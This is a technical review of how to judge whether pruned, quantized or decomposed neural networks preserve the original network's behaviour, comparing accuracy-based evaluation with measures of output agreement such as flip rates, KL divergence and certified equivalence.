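# What it means for a pruned or decomposed neural network to preserve the original's behaviour

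## Pruning, decomposition and what "the same behaviour" has to specify

A trained neural network usually has more parts than its task needs. Engineers shrink such networks by pruning, which removes some of the parts, or by quantization, which stores the network's numbers at lower precision. Researchers also decompose trained networks into components that can together replace the original, so that they can reuse a component elsewhere, verify it separately or work out what it does. Both groups tend to report that the result behaves like the original. This can mean several things, and a network can behave like the original in one sense while differing badly in another.

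The reference network is the original trained network, whose behaviour should be preserved. A compressed network is a smaller version of it, made by pruning or quantization. A decomposed network is a set of components taken from the reference network, plus a rule that combines their outputs into one answer.

### Logits, margins and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image or a piece of text, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, write this function as F: X → ℝ^C, where X is the set of possible inputs and C is the number of classes. The classifier chooses the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between the two highest logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. Language models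 are also classifiers in this sense. Their input is the preceding text, and their classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

Much of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines these networks layer by layer. Each layer takes the vector x from the layer before, computes Wx + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. Each entry is the output of one unit. A single unit is therefore a straight line with one kink, and a whole network is piecewise linear, so verification programs can in principle answer some questions about it exactly.

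The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter the chosen class. For example, suppose the reference network has logits (x, 0.5), where the input x is a single number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The network chooses the first class when x is above 0.5 and the second when x is below, so its decision boundary is the single point 0.5. At x = 0.7, its margin is 0.2. If the true class changes at 0.51, the network is wrong only between 0.50 and 0.51, so its accuracy is 99%.

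### Ways to take a network apart

Weight-level (unstructured) pruning sets individual weights to zero, while unit-level (structured) pruning removes whole neurons, channels or even layers. According to *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), weight-level pruning can greatly reduce the number of parameters, but the zeros are scattered, so the network often needs special hardware or software to run faster. Unit-level pruning leaves smaller, regular matrices that ordinary hardware handles well, but it is harder to remove a large share of the network this way.

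Removing a unit is equivalent to zeroing all the weights attached to it, so pruning individual weights always allows at least as many options as pruning units. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) quantifies the difference in a simplified case, where a random, untrained two-layer ReLU network is pruned until it approximates a given ReLU neuron to within ε. If only whole hidden units can be removed, the number of hidden units in the starting network must grow at least like 1/ε. If individual weights can be removed, growth like log(1/ε) is enough. For ε = 0.001, that means about 1,000 units compared with 7, up to constant factors. Trained networks may not show the same gap, but the result shows that how closely a pruned network can match its target can depend on whether pruning removes whole units or individual weights.

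Pruning methods usually optimise accuracy on a dataset rather than agreement with the reference network. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) define the standard problem as finding the pruned version of a network that has the highest accuracy on a dataset while fitting a given budget. The reference network is the starting point for pruning, but its answers are not part of the objective. If pruning moved the boundary of the small network above from 0.50 to 0.51, the pruned version would score 100% and be selected, although it would disagree with the reference on one input in a hundred.

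Decomposition has three main forms, and they differ in what counts as a component.

Class-wise modules come from software engineering. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, split a trained image classifier into one yes-or-no classifier per class so that a developer could replace or reuse one class without retraining the rest. For each class, they ran its training images through the network and marked as unnecessary the units that stayed at or below zero on all of them. They then added a limited number of images from other classes, because a module built using only images of its own class cannot identify what to reject. They judged the result by top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first choice, and splitting the network lowered it by 1.77%.

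A circuit is a part of the network said to be responsible for some behaviour, which need not be everything the network does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as a subgraph of the network's computation graph, whose nodes may be neurons, attention heads or convolution filters, depending on the level of detail the researcher wants. To test a circuit, researchers run it while holding everything outside it at substitute values, which might be zeros, averages or values recorded on other inputs. This substitution is called patching.

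Parameter components divide up the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) treat all of a network's parameters as one long vector and look for a set of vectors that add up to it, chosen so that any input needs only a few of them. A component can span several attention heads or layers, and need not match any unit an engineer would recognise.

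### Two imperfect copies

Two variants of the small network show how much the readings of "the same behaviour" can differ. The shifted network has logits (x, 0.52), so its boundary is at 0.52. The spiked network equals the reference network except for a narrow dip in its first logit, which falls below 0.5 exactly when x is between 0.90 and 0.91. Pruning could cause such a dip by removing one of two groups of ReLU units that had cancelled each other near 0.9.

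Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a network chooses the true class, and the disagreement rate is the share on which its choice differs from the reference network's.

| Network | Wrong between | Accuracy | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 and 0.51 | 99% | 0% |
| Shifted | 0.51 and 0.52 | 99% | 2% |
| Spiked | 0.50 and 0.51, 0.90 and 0.91 | 98% | 1% |

The shifted network corrects the reference network's only mistakes but makes an equal number of new ones on nearby inputs. The two networks therefore have the same accuracy, even though they disagree on every input between 0.50 and 0.52. The spiked network keeps all the old mistakes and adds some. The shifted network thus ranks above the spiked one on accuracy but below it on agreement with the reference network.

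Both are extreme cases of a general relation. If two classifiers have error rates e and e′, their disagreement rate is at least |e − e′| and at most e + e′, capped at 1, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) set out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The shifted network could have disagreed with its reference on 0% to 2% of inputs, and it reaches the maximum because the two sets of mistakes do not overlap. The spiked network's range is 1% to 3%, and it is at the minimum. The range is narrow when accuracy is high but can be very wide when accuracy is middling. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out that two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no task might disagree in every case.

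Real models do behave like the shifted network. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, illustrate the pattern with an invented case in which a model scores 75% before and after quantization, although 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found milder versions in public records. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed language model and its original on a benchmark task, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy. In the median case of those 145, 7.2% of the items had changed between right and wrong. Because the records include only what people chose to publish, we can't use them to estimate how common the pattern is for compression in general, but it occurs too often in them to be treated as a curiosity.

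### Five things a claim has to fix

A claim that a pruned or decomposed network preserves the original's behaviour is definite once it specifies the output being compared, the inputs, the tolerance, whether the match must hold for all of those inputs or only most, and whether the network's internals must match too.

The output can be a score on a task, the chosen class, or the full set of logits or probabilities. The word "lossless" doesn't specify which of these is preserved. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* traces one use of the word to work that required a compressed network to make the same predictions as its reference, and notes that most people now use it for compression that doesn't reduce accuracy. That earlier work also separated three kinds of change: a right answer turns wrong, a wrong answer turns right, or one wrong answer replaces another. A count of changes between right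 and wrong misses the last kind. Which output matters depends on who is relying on it. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives the example of systems that store a model's past outputs for reuse, or that test whether a new version still answers as the old one did, where every changed token matters, even if it is an improvement.

Specifying the inputs is easy in a toy example but hard in practice. The spiked network is a perfect copy if it never receives an input above 0.9. If every input falls between 0.48 and 0.54, the shifted network disagrees with its reference a third of the time. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

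Published claims are weakest on tolerance. Singh audited 16 claims, from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original. None stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Ten used words such as "negligible" without a number, and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. The claims may well be true, but readers can't check them without a stated tolerance.

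A guarantee for all inputs fails if a single input breaks it. Li and colleagues object that such a guarantee cannot distinguish a compressed network that differs from the original on 0.5% of inputs from one that differs on 10%, since both fail. They propose requiring agreement on at least a stated share of inputs instead. Under this weaker guarantee, the exceptions may be the inputs someone cares about. Ordinary testing gives even less assurance. If the spiked network's spike affects 1% of inputs, a test on 100 random inputs has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of missing it.

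The last choice is whether the internal computation must also match. For inputs between 0 and 1, one ReLU unit can produce the reference network's first logit as ReLU(x), and two units can produce the same logit as 0.3 + ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − x). No test of outputs on this range can distinguish the two networks, but deleting a unit affects them differently. Deleting ReLU(0.3 − x) from the second network changes its first logit for inputs below 0.3 without changing any chosen class, whereas the first network never chooses the first class once its only unit is deleted. This difference hardly matters to someone who wants a smaller network, but someone who wants to explain or edit the original needs to know which of the two it is.

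Six definitions in use are more demanding than equal accuracy, and each settles the five choices differently. Output fidelity means that the compressed network's choices or probabilities stay close to the reference network's over a sample of inputs; Felicio, for instance, counts how often the most likely next token changes. Exact equivalence means identical outputs on every input in a stated set. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, remove neurons only with a proof that the simplified network meets this standard or a stated tolerance. Certified agreement requires a proof that, on every input in a stated set, the outputs differ by at most epsilon or the chosen class is the same. Teuber and colleagues call these properties epsilon-equivalence and top-1 equivalence. Under the boundary contract of Lee and colleagues, a decomposed network must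 agree with its reference on nearly all inputs close to the decision boundary, and its components must be small and share few units. For circuits, Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the whole network's, either across a continuous region of inputs or across a range of substitute values for the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues want the output to be preserved when they remove any combination of the parameter components that are not needed for a given input.

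## The view that preserving measured accuracy is enough

Most work on pruning and decomposition requires only that the smaller network perform the task about as well as the reference network, which is a looser standard than any of these six. For language models, the usual measures are accuracy on a few benchmarks and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives to the token that comes next. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. Both measures compare the smaller network's predictions with the correct answers, without using the reference network's predictions.

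There is a good case for this view, because people train a network to do a task, and the reference network is only one imperfect attempt at it. A rule that penalised every departure from the reference would penalise the shifted network for fixing its reference's only errors. Pruning doesn't always hurt real models either. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), GPT-4o graded a model's reasoning on problems from a mathematics competition, before and after pruning removed 20% of the weights. The pruned model got slightly higher marks, 2.63 against 2.50 with a short reasoning budget and 2.30 against 2.23 with a longer one. These differences are too small to show that pruning improves reasoning, but it is hard to call them damage.

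The case for judging a pruned network by its accuracy is stronger when developers retrain it, as they often do, because retraining is meant to change the network's function. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, even treat pruning as a way to choose starting weights for a small model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters with each of six methods, and trained the resulting models on 50 billion more. Every pruned model beat a model of the same size trained from scratch on those 50 billion tokens. With one method that removes individual weights, average accuracy was 68.1% against 61.6%. When the models trained from scratch got all 250 billion tokens, that method's lead shrank to 0.9 points, and the models pruned with two of the four methods that remove whole layers or channels fell behind. A model trained from scratch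 has no original to resemble, so a developer can only choose between these models by how well they do the task.

### What pruning methods optimise

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, either within each layer or across the whole network. It uses no data. It has worked well on smaller networks, but Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that on a language model with 175 billion parameters, it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity (the share of weights removed), and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

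A small weight can have a large effect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* with a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, and that over some sample texts the values of x₁ have a norm (the square root of their summed squares) of 10, while those of x₂ have a norm of 1. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, w₁, and changes the unit's output by 0.5 × 10 = 5. Removing w₂ would change it by only 1. Large language models are especially prone to this because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest.

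Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input, |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂. Here Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, and Xⱼ holds that input's values over the sample texts. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights that feed each output and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example the scores are 5 and 1, so Wanda removes w₂. A sample of 128 passages of web text was enough for the main experiments.

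SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights. It takes one layer at a time and looks for a mask M of zeros and ones, and new weights Ŵ, that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²,

the squared difference between the original layer's outputs and the pruned layer's outputs on the sample. Finding the best mask and weights together is NP-hard, so SparseGPT approximates the answer by working through the columns of the weight matrix and choosing which weights to remove 128 columns at a time. It relies on an exact formula for removing a single weight. Let H = XXᵀ, a matrix that records how the inputs vary together. Removing weight wₘ and adjusting the others as well as possible adds an error of wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ. The best adjustment is −wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ times column m of H⁻¹.

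Suppose the two inputs in the example usually rise and fall together, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. SparseGPT's formula still selects w₂ for removal, but SparseGPT also raises w₁ from 0.5 to 0.59 to compensate, which cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.19. If the inputs were unrelated, adjusting w₁ would not help, and the formula's error would be the square of Wanda's score, as Sun and colleagues show.

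Both methods therefore imitate the reference network only layer by layer and on a small sample. Researchers then judge the pruned network on the task. At 50% sparsity, Wanda lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 59.7% to 56.2% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and from 67.1% to 67.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The same approach can remove larger parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. REAP, a method from *REAP the Experts* (2025), deletes the experts that contribute least to their layer's output. According to *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), REAP scores each expert by multiplying the norm of its output by its router weight, then averaging the product over the sample tokens sent to that expert.

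### Giving up imitation to remove more

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unseen Frontier* that imitating the reference network has kept pruning from going further, because small errors in each layer compound and no step optimises the layers jointly. They also see no reason why the best sparse network should reproduce the original's internal features. Their method, ELSA, minimises the next-token loss of the whole network subject to a limit on the number of nonzero weights. It alternates between training the weights and pulling them towards a sparse version of themselves. In a test on a small model at 90% sparsity, matching the reference network worked better when data was scarce, but soon levelled off as the data grew, while next-token training kept improving.

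Two methods from autumn 2026 remove weights gradually and retrain along the way. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes ETAPS, which prunes in 32 stages by default and trains a small set of corrections to the surviving weights between stages. It scores each weight by its size times its average absolute gradient. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes BEST, which retrains all the surviving weights. It removes the weights with the smallest ½vw², where w is the weight and v is a running average of its squared gradient. This score estimates how much the loss would rise without the weight.

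The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. ALPS is a more elaborate layer-wise method than SparseGPT. All rows except the last come from Randrianantenaina and colleagues.

| Method | Fitted to | Perplexity at 70% sparsity | Perplexity at 90% | Average accuracy at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | – | 5.5 | 5.5 | 60.2% |
| Wanda | Layer outputs | 77.1 | 6,477 | 32.6% |
| SparseGPT | Layer outputs | 27.8 | 1,369 | 32.2% |
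| ALPS | Layer outputs | 18.9 | 232 | 32.2% |
| ELSA | Next token | 12.4 | 28.0 | 38.4% |
| ETAPS | Next token | 11.0 | 21.0 | 38.8% |
| BEST | Next token | 7.5 | 11.6 | 42.3% |

BEST had an advantage because it trained on 524 million tokens, while ELSA and ETAPS trained on 67 million. With 67 million tokens, BEST still reached a perplexity of 24.3 at 95% sparsity, compared with 28.6 for ETAPS. However, ETAPS is designed to need much less memory than full retraining.

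The accuracy results are less encouraging than the perplexities. Four of the seven benchmarks in this standard set give four options per question and three give two, so guessing would score about 36%. At 90% sparsity the layer-wise methods do no better than guessing, and BEST keeps only about a quarter of the unpruned model's lead over guessing. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their pruned models get worse at mathematical word problems and open questions, and that they only narrowly outperform small unpruned models of comparable size. So even judged by task performance, nobody has yet preserved this model's behaviour at 90% sparsity.

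At low sparsity, most pruning methods stay close to the original model's perplexity. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares about a dozen methods on the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. At 20% sparsity, all of them except magnitude pruning had perplexities between 5.72 and 5.84, compared with 5.68 for the unpruned model. Layer-wise methods are also still improving at moderate sparsity. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) lowers the perplexity of ALPS on LLaMA-2 from 8.24 to 7.94 at 65% sparsity. But figures from different papers are not always comparable. For the same model and dataset at 50% sparsity, *The Sparsity Whisperer* reports a perplexity of 5.88 for ALPS, while the ELSA paper reports 6.86.

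Accuracy also depends on the format of the test. Perplexity alone is inadequate, as *EPTS* (2026) notes, so evaluations usually add multiple-choice benchmarks. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that pruned models can pass multiple-choice tests and still fail to generate the answer. On open-ended questions in Swahili, pruning half of a model's weights with Wanda lowered accuracy by 23.5 points. With one worked example in the prompt, the drop was 5.5 points. The pruned network was the same in both tests, so a claim that pruning preserved accuracy has to specify the format as well as the task.

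### Modules that developers can recombine

Software engineers who decompose networks into class-wise modules have also relied on accuracy. Pan and Rajan's first method, from 2020, handled only fully connected layers, where it could delete the connections of every unit that was inactive for a class. Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position in an image, so deleting a weight at one position would delete it everywhere. Their later method instead records which output positions are inactive for a class.

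It adds about as many images from other classes as there are of the target class. With 200 classes and 1,000 target images, for instance, it adds five images from each other class. It then averages the final connections of all the other classes into a single "not this class" output, and works backwards through the network to remove units that serve only that output. To classify an image, it runs all the modules and combines their answers by voting.

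The loss of accuracy averaged 1.77 points but varied widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 87.0% for one network and from 85.3% to 78.6% for another. Networks that combined modules from different datasets were on average 7.63 points less accurate than new networks trained for the combined task.

*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extends the approach to networks that process sequences, and reports that decomposition comes "at a very small cost". To test reuse, the researchers combined modules for two classes and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. They did the same with modules that translate English into different languages. These comparisons test whether reusing modules can replace training a new network, but not whether the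 modules still behave as they did inside the original one.

Later methods prepare the network for decomposition during training. Modularizing-while-training (MwT; Qi and colleagues, 2024) attaches a mask generator to each layer to steer different classes towards different weights. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, use no masks and instead add three terms to the training loss. These encourage similar activations for images of the same class, dissimilar activations for images of different classes, and sparse activations overall. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, object that both methods penalise similarity between classes, which can discourage useful sharing.

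After training a network, Ngo and colleagues put a unit in a class's module if it is active on at least 90% of that class's training images. To build a classifier for a chosen set of classes, they merge the modules layer by layer, keeping only one copy of each shared unit. The classifier then picks the class with the highest logit. On CIFAR-10, the merged classifiers averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. The average module held 2.7% of the network's weights, and two modules shared 1.4% on average. Nearly all the sharing was in the early layers, which detect edges and textures.

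MwT normally retrains its modules after recombining them. Without that step, Ngo and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47.9% on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on the 100-class version. The argument from retraining therefore fails for module reuse. A developer who wants a small model need not care whether its ability came from the parent or from retraining, but someone who wants to reuse a module needs the ability to be in it already. The 94.5% figure also doesn't show that an existing network could be split this way without losing accuracy, because the ordinary network used for comparison is not the one that supplied the modules.

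### What a test score guarantees

Suppose the n test inputs are independent draws from the distribution the network will face in use, and nobody used them to choose or tune the network. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). For 10,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. If someone tests 20 pruned networks on the same inputs and reports the best, the margin has to cover all 20 and grows to about 1.8 points.

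The guarantee covers only accuracy on that distribution, not accuracy on unfamiliar inputs or agreement with the reference network. Accuracy scores can leave a wide range of possible disagreement between the two networks. One of Pan and Rajan's two CIFAR-10 networks fell from 85.3% to 78.6%. The error rates are therefore 14.7% and 21.4%, so the decomposed network could have disagreed with its reference on anything from 6.7% to 36.1% of the test images. Another of their networks, on a harder dataset with 200 classes, fell only from 33.2% to 32.6%, but could have disagreed with its reference on anything from 0.6% to 100% of the images.

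Lee, Seong and colleagues object to relying on test accuracy because a test set samples the possible inputs very sparsely. Someone who only needs the network to do a task can accept that sparse sampling, provided the test set resembles the task. But a paper that concludes from test accuracy that decomposition preserved the network's behaviour is claiming more than its measurements support.

### Pruning with a proved error bound

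Some pruning methods come with theorems, but these don't always concern the pruned network's answers. Lee, Jang and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth and not too far from convex, a certain kind of gradient step cannot improve any limit point of the ELSA procedure. They don't prove how low the loss will be at that point.

Coreset methods bound the change in the outputs. A coreset is a small weighted sample that stands in for a larger set. In *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds* (2018), Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues randomly sample the weights entering each unit, favouring the important ones, and enlarge those they keep to make up for those they drop.

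The idea is easiest to see for a unit whose weights wⱼ and inputs aⱼ(x) are all non-negative. Ignoring the bias, its output before the ReLU is z(x) = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ(x). The sensitivity sⱼ of a weight is the largest share of z(x) that it contributes on any input, and S is the sum of the sensitivities. The method draws m weights with replacement, choosing weight j with probability sⱼ/S, and multiplies each drawn weight by S/(m·sⱼ). The expected total is then z(x), and no single draw can contribute more than S/m times z(x). By a standard Chernoff bound, the relative error on any given input exceeds ε (for ε up to 1) with probability at most 2exp(−ε²m/3S).

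If S is 5, this guarantee requires about 7,950 draws to keep the error within 10% with 99% probability, and about 320 even to keep it within 50%. Some draws will repeat, but the main internal layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are only 4,096 units wide, so the bound would justify little pruning there.

Negative weights make this harder because the method samples positive and negative contributions separately, and their errors can add up. If the positive part is 10 and the negative part is 9.9, a 1% error in each can shift the output by 0.199, although the output is only 0.1. The method therefore needs a larger sample when large contributions nearly cancel, and such cancellation could produce the spiked network.

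For a whole ReLU network, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every output of the pruned network is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the reference network's output. It assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the small sample used to estimate the sensitivities, and that the largest shares in this sample are close enough to the largest that occur. *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to removing whole filters from convolutional networks.

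The probability 1 − δ covers both the random pruning and the choice of a new input, so it isn't a guarantee for any particular pruned network. With δ = 0.01, pruning could have a 10% chance of producing a network that violates the bound on 10% of inputs.

Unlike a test score, this bound describes agreement with the reference network, but a small relative error can still change the chosen class. The shifted network, which only raises one logit from 0.5 to 0.52, meets the bound with ε = 0.04 on every input and still disagrees with its reference on 2% of them. If the logits are positive, the bound guarantees the same choice only when the reference network's highest logit is more than (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times its second highest.

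Recent work on language models also uses error bounds, but in a more limited role. *REAP the Experts* justifies deleting the experts that contribute least by arguing that this minimises a bound on the error in a layer's output. Its evidence that the whole model still works is the accuracy the pruned model retains on generative tasks.

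## The view that the compressed network should reproduce the original's outputs

A company may spend months testing a model before compressing it for release. The test results still apply if the compressed model gives the same answers as the original, but they may not if it only has the same accuracy, because it can make different mistakes. This is the main argument for judging a compressed network by how closely its outputs match the original's, whether or not the original is right.

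Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, made the case for BERT, a language model then in wide use for classifying text. They worried that compression could introduce biases nobody had checked for, and that it could distort the model's probabilities, which some systems rely on to decide when to stop computing early. They proposed two measures. Label loyalty is one minus the disagreement rate. Probability loyalty is 1 − √JS. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, compares the two models' probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

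JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where the KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions, taken under the first of them.

In one experiment, the original model scored 84.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Pruning 45% of its attention heads lowered accuracy to 80.9%, and the pruned model gave the same label as the original on 87.8% of inputs, a measure called label loyalty. Retraining the pruned model on the correct labels raised accuracy to 83.2% and loyalty to 89.1%. Retraining it to imitate the original's probabilities raised them further, to 84.2% and 93.3%. Imitation therefore improved accuracy as well as loyalty, at least at this moderate level of pruning. The final model still disagreed with the original on 6.7% of inputs, although its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower.

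### Counting flips

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) raised the same concern about large language models. They separate capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, which compare a compressed model with its original. They argue that distance metrics are the better test of whether compression worked, because people compress a model to get a cheaper replacement for it.

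"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" tested six quantization schemes, mostly on chat models from the Llama-2 and Yi families, using seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Only one scheme, which stored the weights at 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused few flips. Pruning more layers from a 13-billion-parameter model, or more weights with the Wanda method, also steadily increased flips, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, hardly moved at first.

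Dutta and colleagues count a flip only when an answer changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about these and partly because two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong text on tasks with free-form answers. Including these changes would have raised the flip counts by 19% on one multiple-choice benchmark and by 43% on MMLU.

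Many answers can flip without changing accuracy much because wrong answers are less stable than right ones. This partly offsets the fact that a wrong answer can change to another wrong option. Under one 4-bit scheme, the largest Llama-2 model changed 5.0% of its correct answers on MMLU but 13.2% of its wrong ones, because its wrong answers tended to have smaller margins. If such a model gets 60% of four-option questions right, 3.0% of all its answers go from right to wrong, and another 5.3% are wrong answers that change. If a third of those land on the correct option, 1.8% of all answers go from wrong to right. The flip rate is then 4.8%, but accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. In practice, more than a third tend to land on the correct option, so the two kinds of flip cancel more closely.

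Flips also coincided with some loss of quality in longer answers. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 two-part questions, giving the largest Llama-2 model 7.43 out of 10 and its quantized versions between 6.80 and 7.23. But one quantized version of a smaller model scored 0.35 higher than its original, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. The same noise could account for part of the drops. The researchers describe flips only as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not do visible harm.

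Rababah and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. This differs from a flip rate because a perfect copy of a model with 60% accuracy would score only 60%.

### From probabilities to changed choices

Flip counts don't measure changes in probability that leave the top choice the same. To measure these, researchers usually report the KL divergence or the total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. Total variation is the smallest amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and the compressed network gives each 0.50. The total variation is 0.02 and the KL divergence is 0.0008. If compression moves twice as much probability, so that the two tokens swap probabilities, the total variation doubles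 to 0.04 but the KL divergence quadruples to 0.0032.

Felicio studied how many changed choices such figures imply, using 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies were made in nine ways: simple rounding of the weights, two more careful quantization methods (GPTQ and AWQ), three methods of pruning weights (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT), removing whole layers, storing the attention cache at lower precision, and adding random noise to the weights.

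The texts included maths problems, exam questions and encyclopedia articles. For most of them, the original model generated a continuation, using its most likely token at each step. Felicio then ran both models on this text and compared their probabilities for the next token at every position. Because the copy was always given the original's text up to that point, one changed token could not cause another. A flip here is any change in the most likely token, regardless of whether it is correct.

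The flip rate was close to the average total variation, without any fitted constant. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.04 usually means that about 4% of tokens change. The ratio rose from about 1.00 on maths problems to 1.21 on ordinary prose.

KL divergence is harder to convert into flips. For one model on one set of texts, flips grow roughly as its square root, as the example above suggests. But the ratio of flips to the root ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across the 54 combinations of model and text. Most of this variation arises because reports average the KL divergence over tokens before the root is taken. Suppose two copies have an average KL divergence of 0.01, but the first has 0.01 at every position, while the second has 0.04 at a quarter of positions and zero at the rest. The average root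 is 0.1 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the first changes about twice as many tokens. Maths problems resemble the second case, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

KL divergence still ranks methods well when they are compared on the same model and texts. Felicio took pairs of compressed copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. For KL divergence, this happened in 0.2% of pairs that shared a model and a set of texts, but in 10.8% of pairs that shared neither. For total variation, it happened in 1.3% of pairs that shared neither.

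The estimation method also matters. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL divergence from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 whole texts. The median was 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit quantization, 0.49 for 4-bit quantization and 0.40 for fine-tuning. Copies of one small model trained from different random seeds differed by only about 0.1. On this scale, 4-bit quantization is barely worse than 8-bit, whereas in Felicio's data, simple rounding to 4 bits gave a median divergence about 120 times as large as rounding to 8 bits. The studies used different models, quantization methods and estimators, so a KL divergence of 0.4 in one report can't be compared with 0.4 in another.

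### A bound on the flip rate

Part of the link between total variation and flips is a theorem. Suppose token i is the original's first choice at some position, and the compressed network prefers token j. Write p for the original's probabilities and q for the compressed network's, so that qⱼ ≥ qᵢ. Let δ be the original's probability margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities. Then

δ ≤ pᵢ − pⱼ ≤ (pᵢ − qᵢ) + (qⱼ − pⱼ).

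The first inequality holds because pⱼ cannot exceed the second-highest probability. The second holds because its right-hand side exceeds pᵢ − pⱼ by qⱼ − qᵢ, which is not negative. The first bracket is how much probability token i loses, and the second is how much token j gains. Since probabilities sum to one, the total lost by some tokens equals the total gained by the others, and this amount is the total variation at that position. Neither bracket can exceed it, so δ is at most twice the total variation, and a flip requires a total variation of at least δ/2.

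With probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, δ is 0.04, so a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.02. Moving exactly 0.02 from the first token to the second ties them at 0.50.

To turn this into a bound on the flip rate, pick any threshold h and let F(h) be the share of positions where δ is below h. In the worst case, all of these flip. The remaining positions can flip only where the total variation is at least h/2. If its average over all positions is TV, then by Markov's inequality at most a share 2TV/h of them can reach that level. Therefore

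flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2TV/h.

Suppose the average total variation is 0.01 and 5% of positions have a probability margin below 0.2. With h = 0.2, the flip rate is at most 0.05 + 0.10, or 15%. Based on the observed ratio, it would probably be about 1%. Choosing a better h tightens the bound only slightly, and Felicio found that the copies' flip rates were typically 16% of the bound.

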